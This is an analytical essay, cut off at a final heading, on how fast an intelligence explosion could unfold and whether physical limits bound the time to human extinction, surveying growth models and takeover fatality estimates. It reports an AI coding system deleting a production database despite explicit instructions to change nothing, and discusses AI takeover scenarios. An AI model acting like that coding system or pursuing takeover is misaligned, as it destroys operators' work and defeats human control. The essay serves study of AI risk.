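# How fast an intelligence explosion could become, and whether physical laws limit how quickly it could end human life

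## What is being timed, and what would count as a physical limit?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of AI systems, caused by AI systems helping to build better ones. Some writers on AI risk think it could lead to human extinction within days or even hours. Others think that experiments, factories, waste heat and the machines' dependence on people would stretch the process over years, or stop it. They disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they time different events and use "physical limit" to mean very different obstacles.

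The British statistician I. J. Good made the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper is hopeful in tone and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

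Later writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps create a more capable successor, which helps create the next. The philosopher David Chalmers restates Good's argument in this form in *The Singularity*. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three such loops: AI improving its own software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more chips.

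None of this sets a speed. Davidson and colleagues decline to set a threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an explosion, since any threshold would be arbitrary. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, defend Good's conclusion but would still call a century-long climb to a thousand times human ability an explosion of sorts. So a person can accept all of Good's argument without expecting dramatic change within hours.

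The usual vocabulary for speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a "takeoff". It begins when a machine matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. In between there may be a "crossover", after which the system's own work, rather than the work of others, drives most of its improvement.

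Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The boundaries are loose, since weeks fall between fast and moderate. The textbook from the AI safety centre CeSIA also distinguishes speed from smoothness, because progress can be very quick without any sudden jump.

Bostrom concedes that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution decades to centuries. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, because the effort going into AI would rise steeply around human level while the difficulty of improving it might not. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, ranks this among the most controversial arguments in the book and finds it unconvincing. One weak point is the assumption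 that a project would be close to the crossover when it reached human level.

The three categories matter because each would leave people with different options. In a slow takeoff, Bostrom argues, governments could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, they could use the systems they already had but would have little time to develop others. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations made beforehand, and people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that decisions would arrive far faster than human institutions can handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

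Given those stakes, surprisingly little has been written about how long the whole process would take. Forecasts of when a superintelligence will arrive are far more common. Readers of online forums about AI risk have asked how long extinction would take once one existed, and have received few worked answers. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, implied in his essay "AGI Ruin" that the end would be rapid but gave no timeline, as a critic observed in *Contra EY*.

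### Three phases

Bostrom's ranges cover only the growth of intelligence. An AI that has become far more capable than humanity may still lack the means to kill anyone. The time from the start of takeoff to extinction has three phases. In the capability phase, AI becomes far more capable than people. In the build-up phase, it turns that capability into machines, materials and influence in the physical world. The lethal phase runs from the first mass deaths to the last human death.

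Claims about speed often describe one phase but get repeated as though they covered all three. Suppose the capability phase took two years, the build-up phase five years, and the lethal phase one day. "Everyone dies in a day" would accurately describe the lethal phase, but that day would come after seven years of earlier phases. People could also make the reverse mistake and assume that a long process must have a long lethal phase. The essay *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a far slower course of events, but its timescale doesn't determine the length of the lethal phase, which could still be a single day.

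The phases may not happen in sequence. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI and robots could multiply physical production, describes the build-up as starting after the intelligence explosion and running more slowly, partly because robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make smarter AI. But robots building chip factories would belong to both phases, because this is physical construction that also makes AI more capable. A failed attempt by an AI to seize power might also kill many people long before any AI had the means to kill everyone. And an AI that could get what it needed through existing factories and people might require very little build-up of its own.

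There is no agreed point at which to start timing an intelligence explosion, so two authors can publish different durations for the same scenario. Loosemore and Goertzel start when a machine good enough to do AI research begins work in a research laboratory. Bostrom starts when AI matches an ordinary adult, which would come sooner if AI reached the level of a general household helper before that of a researcher. Both points are hard to identify in real systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

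People may also have less warning than the elapsed time suggests. Bostrom points out that a moderate takeoff might stay secret while it unfolded, known only to a small group of insiders. A five-year build-up gives people five years to respond only if they can see it and recognise what it is for.

### Loss of control, mass death and extinction

A second confusion is about which event ends the period being timed. People often give one date for AI taking over, billions of people dying and humanity going extinct, although these are separate events.

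Loss of control has no settled definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the view of Stix and colleagues, this has arguably happened already, because a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues thought it implausible that systems on the market in 2025 met that test. A countdown that begins at loss of control might therefore have begun already, or might never begin,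 depending on which definition is used.

The same study sorts outcomes by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" covers events people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort. Only "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, includes extinction. Stix and colleagues drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. The others included blackouts, pandemics, a war and economic disruption.

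Permanent loss of control would not determine how many people die. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, considers what would happen if AI systems with aims contrary to their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of living people, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are little more than one informed person's judgement.

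Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction by AI takeover counts any death of the whole species within 300 years of the takeover, so it doesn't mean a 25% chance that everyone dies that week. The largest share of the estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that kills people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. Killing in the course of the takeover itself adds about 5 points, and a specific wish to kill people adds about 4. Deaths from industrial expansion can happen only as fast as the industry grows, while the speed of a deliberate attack would depend on other factors.

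Mass death can also fall far short of extinction. If 99% of eight billion people died, about 80 million would be left, more than the population of France. Extinction takes until the last person dies, and how quickly most people could die is a poor guide to how long that would be.

### What kind of limit?

A journey from London to New York illustrates three kinds of obstacle. Light covers the distance in about a fiftieth of a second, and nothing can cover it faster. This is a physical limit, which follows from the laws of nature and which no design can evade. An airliner needs seven or eight hours. This is an engineering limit, which holds for known or foreseeable designs but which a better design might overcome. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, made the crossing in about three and a half hours. The passenger may then spend an hour in the queue at passport control, which is a removable bottleneck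 because adding officers would shorten it without any new invention.

These limits can be very far apart. Bostrom notes that light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so the speed of light doesn't matter in practice to human travellers. It would matter to a digital mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, because sending a signal across the globe would seem to take about as long as the flight seems to take to a passenger.

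Discussions of AI tend to mix the three. In a forum post that Loosemore and Goertzel reprint, the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven candidates for the main limit on how fast intelligence can amplify itself: economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, the supply of hardware, bandwidth, and delays due to the speed of light. Only the last is plainly a physical limit. Lack of investment can be fixed, and Loosemore and Goertzel expect governments and companies to fix it as soon as anyone demonstrates a working human-level system. Hardware and bandwidth have physical ceilings, but engineering and money constrain them at any given moment.

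Gathering information is the hard case, because experiments take time and it is difficult to know which ones have to. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow in order to study how to make a chip. They suggest that a cleverer experimenter might learn the same thing from tiny experiments that never require a full crystal. This is a fair warning against calling a step unavoidable merely because everyone has always had to wait for it, but it isn't evidence that the shortcut exists. They also grant that some crucial experiments may be impossible to speed up.

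The delays that Davidson and colleagues list for AI development reflect current technology rather than physical law. They estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, moving to a new chip technology takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. All of these delays might shrink, they write, as AI drives technical progress. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects takeoff in days or hours as absurd because scientific and engineering projects do not move that fast. This is hard to dispute as a summary of past projects, but the essay identifies no law of nature behind the pattern and allows that human-level AI might change it somewhat.

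A limit on how far growth can go is also different from a limit on how fast it can get there. Physics may cap how powerful computers can become, but that cap would not determine whether reaching it takes a century or a week.

### Minimum times and forecasts

A process takes at least as long as its slowest unavoidable step. Loosemore and Goertzel use the old example that nine women cannot produce one baby in one month. Extra workers, money or intelligence can shorten the rest of a process, but not such a step. If 10 days of a 100-day project go to something that nobody can hurry or replace, the project still takes 10 days even if everything else becomes instantaneous.

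Where unavoidable steps must follow one another, their times add up. Where they can run side by side, only the longest counts. Let *c*, *b* and *l* stand for the least time that the capability, build-up and lethal phases could each take, and *T* for the time from the start of takeoff to extinction. If each phase has to finish before the next begins, then

*T* ≥ *c* + *b* + *l*.

If the phases can overlap completely, the guarantee weakens to

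*T* ≥ the largest of *c*, *b* and *l*.

If a phase turns out to be unnecessary, its minimum is zero.

A step can be unavoidable on one route to superintelligence and absent from another. Bostrom considers the genetic selection of more intelligent people, where children have to grow up, and he takes this "inevitable maturational lag" to count strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by that route. The lag does not apply to software. A minimum time for the whole process has to hold for the fastest possible route, even if nobody has thought of it yet, so physical limits carry more weight here than engineering limits.

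To be certain, a physical lower bound has to leave out every obstacle that might be overcome, so it tends to be very low. For example, a fiftieth of a second is a correct lower bound on the delivery of a parcel from London to New York, but it is no help to someone waiting for the parcel. Similarly, if the laws of physics permitted extinction within a day of the start of takeoff, that would not make a day likely, or mean that any machine could come close to it. A forecast has to weigh engineering limits and removable bottlenecks, and guess how quickly someone or something will overcome them, so even a well-argued forecast of twenty years does not show that ten are impossible.

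In a feedback loop, the relevant step is one full pass through the loop. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the physical time this takes the generation time, and argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the generation time could not get any shorter.

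## Can self-improvement become arbitrarily fast?

In some equations for self-improving AI, capability becomes infinite on a definite date. If one of these equations held at every level of capability, the capability phase would have no minimum length, because any finite amount of further progress would fit into the last moments before that date.

Ord begins *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with a simple equation of this kind. Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's capability and *t* the time. The rate at which *A* rises depends on how high it already is:

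d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace and the exponent *r* sets the shape of the curve. When *r* = 1, *A* grows exponentially, as with compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote, which Ord calls singular growth. If *r* is 2, *k* is 1, *A* starts at 1 and time is measured in years, then *A* reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year. It exceeds any finite number before the year ends.

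The exponent doesn't have to be close to 2 for growth to reach infinity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that an exponent closer to 1 only delays the asymptote, as long as it stays above 1. If *k* and the starting level are both 1, growth reaches infinity after 10 units of time with an exponent of 1.1 and after 100 units with an exponent of 1.01.

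Economists have a reason to expect an exponent in this region. Their standard equation for the growth of ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the amount of research labour and *δ* the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. Ord takes it to be at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The positive number *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially.

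That changes if AI does the research. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software and *C* for the computing power that a laboratory devotes to research. The labour available is then *L* = *CA*, a product known as effective compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the equation we started with, and *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is singular whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the extra labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it down. Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, in which the same hardware does more and more research. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

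In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) borrow values for the equation: a *λ* of 1.40, which is higher than Ord allows, and a *β* of 1.01, which together give an exponent of 1.39. Starting at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, capability in the model reaches infinity after about 17 months. They then let improvements arrive at random instead of smoothly. If each improvement doubles capability, reaching infinity takes 19 months on average, and between 10 and 32 months in 90% of cases. They say these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

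Hardly anyone expects growth to actually reach infinity. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population left the curve around 1970, according to Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He still defends such models. Equations for gravity also produce infinities, which physicists treat as marking the point where a theory stops applying. A growth model could likewise be accurate for a while, and over an enormous range of capability, before factors it leaves out become dominant.

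### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Nothing obliges progress to follow a power of *A*. Ord therefore replaces the power with a general function, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and asks how long the climb takes. Each small step in *A* takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the current speed, *f*(*A*). The time to reach infinity is the sum of all these times:

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from the starting level to infinity

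If *f* stays positive and this integral is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the integral is infinite, *A* may still rise without limit, but it remains finite at every date.

If *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*, it grows faster than exponentially but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Starting from *A* = 2, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a unit of time, the hundredth about a hundredth, and so on. The doublings keep getting quicker, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. Growth would still be very fast, since the first million doublings would take only about 14 units of time.

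Such growth could arise, in Ord's example, if *A* counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, partly because he found infinite knowledge implausible. But Moravec found that merely squaring the logarithm brings back the asymptote, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time. His earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), models computers that produce the knowledge used to improve computers. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

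### Feedback comes in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement feeds back at once. In practice, a laboratory has to design and train a new AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. In AI research, each step may take months or years.

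If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, *A* is finite at any given date. Only a finite number of rounds can have finished by then, and each has added a finite amount to *A*. This holds however large the gains are and however fast they grow from one round to the next.

Singular growth therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all finish within one year. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. He says that *A* meets the "boundlessness condition" if the gains from successive rounds eventually add up to more than any finite amount.

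Ord's theorem is that growth in rounds is singular exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together their gains carry *A* past every level.

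Ord illustrates the sharp division between singular and non-singular growth with two imaginary loops. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Growth is extremely fast but not singular. In the other, the *n*th round takes very slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, yet growth is singular. If both start at *A* = 1, then after four rounds, or about two units of time, *A* has 620 digits in the non-singular loop. In the singular loop it has reached only 3.1, and it needs roughly 100 units of time to reach infinity. Whether growth is singular can therefore be a poor guide to how fast it is at any level that matters to people.

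Li and colleagues get a similar result by keeping time continuous but adding a fixed delay, so that AI research labour depends on the software of, say, three months ago. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the asymptote. With their borrowed numbers and a three-month delay, the logarithm of *A* still ends up doubling about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain in 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain 6.4 months later. They also note that the proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel.

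### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

The best-known model in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Infinitely many doublings would be completed within four years.

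In Solomonoff's own version, the research community consists of people plus purchased machines. It grows with annual spending multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys, and that computing power improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. The date of the infinity therefore depends on the budget. If a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human computer science community, at the prices of the starting date, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and at a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite either. He wrote that an infinity usually means that the equations have broken down. Calling infinity "a bit high", he instead predicted at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years in the case with a tenth of the spending.

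Suppose the simplified version has a minimum generation time, so that no doubling can take less than one month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but it and every later doubling now take a month. Thirty doublings, which multiply speed by about a billion, then take just under six years instead of four. From the sixth doubling onwards, growth is an ordinary exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year.

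| Shortest possible doubling | Time for 30 doublings | Doublings per year once at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | No limit |
| One day | 4.05 years | 365 |
| One month | 6 years | 12 |
| Six months | 17 years | 2 |
| One year | 31 years | 1 |

With no minimum doubling time, the thirtieth doubling would take about a tenth of a second, which is hard to imagine if it involves making a chip. A one-day minimum would rule that out but add less than three weeks to the total. The early, slow doublings take up most of the four years, so a minimum would have to be months long to change the overall timing much.

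### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time. The loops that could feed an intelligence explosion vary enormously in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects an AI that only rewrites its scaffold to run out of improvements soon, because the underlying model stays the same.

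He sketches the course of an explosion on this basis. Human researchers at first produce exponential progress at the familiar rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as they keep falling. Once they reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate if each generation still multiplies capability by a constant factor. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and growth levels off. In this picture, faster-than-exponential growth is temporary and can end while capability is still far below its ceiling.

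Ord lists several possible ceilings that are lower than perfect intelligence, the one writers often assume. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Any intelligence has limited resources to run on, and our solar system has only one star. An explosion could also end at the best silicon chip or the best neural network, either of which may fall far short of what physics permits. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, such as things that people know how to do but have never put into words. Or the AI that starts the process may have a flaw that stalls it early. Many of these are engineering limits, so a different kind of hardware or algorithm could raise them. Ord's argument for a minimum generation time is of the same sort, because it rests on his judgement about the loops he can think of and doesn't derive a specific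 time from physical law.

### Infinities that come from the measure

Researchers disagree about what *A* should measure, and the choice affects the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that singular growth stays singular on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too.

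Other changes of measure can create or remove an infinity. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. At the start it makes a mistake once in 10 tasks on average. After nine months it makes one in 100, and after ten months it makes none, so the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. Yet the success rate has risen by the same amount each month, and nothing extraordinary has happened to the machine. Ord calls an infinity that depends on the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics.

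He warns that this weakness affects a widely used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" reported by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's test. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might do much harder work with less computing power. Similarly, even unlimited effective compute might not produce good performance in fields where nobody can check answers automatically, because much recent training depends on such checks.

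### What each round gains

Ord's theorem is mostly about how long each round of self-improvement takes, while Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is mostly about how much each round produces. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more hardware for itself.

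He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late, when fission products broke down further, so its intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had multiplied on their own by the same 1.0006 per generation, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

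Yudkowsky describes a range of outcomes for AI. If the returns on self-improvement are poor, each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress stalls. If they are slightly better than break-even, AI speeds up the economy gradually, and he cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. If returns are high and quick, so that an AI can reinvest without waiting for new factories, the result is a full intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks this last outcome is the most likely.

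Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, each step from early hominids to modern humans should have taken far longer than the last, and the fossil record shows no such pattern. Human inventors have also never been able to spend their profits on bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky raises a serious objection to his own argument: most of our advantage over chimpanzees may have come from crossing a single threshold, such as the ability to pass on knowledge through language, which can't be crossed again. He replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. That is reasonable, but he admits that the evolutionary record is hard to quantify. Even if he interprets it correctly, it is evidence about whether improvement gets harder, not about how long a round of improvement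 would take on a computer.

Ord's theorem doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his argument doesn't depend on an infinity. He describes his own version of the shrinking doublings, in which computer speed doubles after 18 months, then 9, then 4½, and becomes infinite after three years. But he says that he wouldn't trust it as a quantitative estimate, and that he expects new generations of chips to matter little. An AI choosing between ways to improve itself would prefer quick ones. If it can keep finding them, changes that each improve it by a factor of 1.001 in an hour are far better than one that improves it a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly changes compound to a factor of about 6,300 over the year.

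Yudkowsky and Ord disagree about the condition about finding more of them. Yudkowsky accepts that improvements from changing code will eventually reach a limit, but he supposes that an AI could first become capable enough to create much better hardware by some faster route. Ord expects the quick loops to saturate early unless the slow ones also advance. Neither has measurements that would settle the disagreement.

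Yudkowsky acknowledges that some work has to wait for the outside world. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held up by telescope time, he notes, whereas mathematicians need little except thought. AI research falls somewhere in between. Its experiments are computations, so faster computers shorten them, but a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish.

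### What a minimum leaves open

Every round of improvement takes some time, because computing a result and sending it anywhere both take time. In that sense physics excludes singular growth, but that doesn't mean an intelligence explosion must be slow. If each round took one second and doubled capability, a billionfold gain would take half a minute.

Long rounds don't guarantee slow growth either, because the gains per round can increase. Suppose every round takes a month, and successive rounds bring one doubling, then two, four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 doublings, or a factor of about two billion, in five months, though such growth can never reach infinity in a finite time. If rounds instead took three months, which is what Davidson and colleagues estimate for training a leading model, and each brought a tenfold gain, a billionfold gain would take nine rounds, or 27 months. A minimum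 time per round therefore sets a minimum length for the capability phase only if there is also a limit on how much one round can achieve. If at least ten rounds are necessary and each takes at least a week, the phase lasts at least ten weeks, but Ord's theorem gives neither the number of rounds needed nor the minimum time for each.

Even a one-time increase in the speed of progress can be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but doesn't accelerate it further. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, leaving less time for safety research and for governments to respond.

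Watching the growth rate would not reveal whether an asymptote was coming either. If capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would imply that one was approaching, but Ord points out that the same pattern, continued indefinitely, never produces one. Whether growth is singular depends on the entire future course of the process, which no stretch of data can establish. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance the starting pace and the acceleration to look for. If each improvement doubles capability, this observer would need to see about nine to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth with reasonable confidence. By then, less than a tenth of the originally expected time would be left. Progress in many small steps would give earlier warning.

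For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times. He particularly wants figures for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. Data on how far and how fast those times are falling would be better evidence than the growth rate alone. However, he cautions that near the borderline even small measurement errors could hide which way the process will go.

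## How fast is AI research accelerating, and how fast could it become?

Ord's theory doesn't specify how long a round of improvement lasts or how much it gains, and both are needed to estimate the length of the capability phase. Davidson and colleagues give rough values for both in the three loops they describe. In the software loop, AI takes over the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. In the chip technology loop, it takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots take over the physical work too, from mining raw materials to running the finished factories.

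| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% |

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in this order because software research is entirely virtual and robotics has advanced slowly. Each new loop would add to those already running, so they put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three. They are least confident about the loop that could move fastest. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

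They find several scenarios plausible. In the fastest, software alone improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. In another, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until there are better chips or more of them. In the slowest, progress accelerates only once AI and robots run the whole chip industry, starting at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becoming extremely fast.

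### Whether the pace keeps rising

When AI first takes over research, progress speeds up because there is more labour. It then keeps speeding up if doubling the cognitive input to research more than doubles software efficiency, because each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of cognitive input produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

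That range includes both an explosion and near-stagnation. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, researchers never duplicate one another's work, improvements feed back into research immediately, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If returns are 1.2, each doubling in Jones's equation takes about 11% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes a little over six months. If returns are 3.6, the same gain takes two and a half months. If they are 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and the gain takes about 1,500 years. Two and a half months is less than the three months that Davidson and colleagues allow for training a single model, so training time would matter most where returns are highest.

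They also consider how fast progress could conceivably become. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain, which they count as roughly equal to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took three years. If effective compute doubled every day, the same gain would take ten days, about 100 times faster.

The argument for daily doubling is thin, and Davidson and colleagues present it as a theoretical limit and not a forecast. On the software side, developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that selected improvements of this kind are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. The hardware argument relies on fruit flies, whose population can double in about a day under ideal conditions, doubling the total quantity of fly brain. But unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't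 run arbitrary software, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose computing power might take longer to copy. They also expect the quick software improvements to run out, after which the pace would again depend on how long training takes.

Even daily doubling would be slow by the standard of Bostrom's fast takeoff. Three days of doubling would bring an eightfold gain, far less than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A takeoff could finish in three days only if an eightfold gain were enough to get from human level to superintelligence.

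### The case against a takeoff in hours

Davidson and colleagues call Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would happen within days, very unlikely. New hardware could contribute little in that time. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but judging by the growth of Nvidia's sales, they take around a year to print as many chips as already exist. The AI would therefore have to make nearly all its gains on the chips it started with, and training each new AI model would take months. Davidson and colleagues add that a published model of takeoff speeds gives a takeoff of months even with very aggressive settings.

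They also say that the language models of 2025 were arguably at human level by the standards of the older debate, and no superintelligence followed. This counts against Bostrom's claim as he worded it, since he measured the time to superintelligence from when AI matches an ordinary adult. It counts less against someone who measures from when AI can do all of AI research, because the 2025 models could not do that.

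The three months for training is an estimate from early 2025, and companies seldom publish how long a run lasts. Later evidence suggests that training can take less time. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These dates show a new model finishing training every month or two, but they don't show how long each one took, because training runs can overlap.

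Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. A million such chips would take about three days if the work could be divided among them without losing efficiency.

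Some large gains don't require better pretraining. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly equal in loss but scored 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems. Reinforcement learning takes time too, but because it can produce gains like these, the length of a pretraining run does not set the length of every round of improvement.

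A large training run may typically have taken three months in 2025, but rounds of improvement lasting a few weeks already look feasible. Rounds lasting hours would require far more chips for each run, or improvements that need hardly any training. Neither would break a law of nature, so the case against a takeoff within hours rests on engineering limits, especially the expectation that quick changes to a finished model will stop producing gains long before it is superintelligent. Ord shares that expectation, but Yudkowsky doubts it.

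### More researchers, the same number of chips

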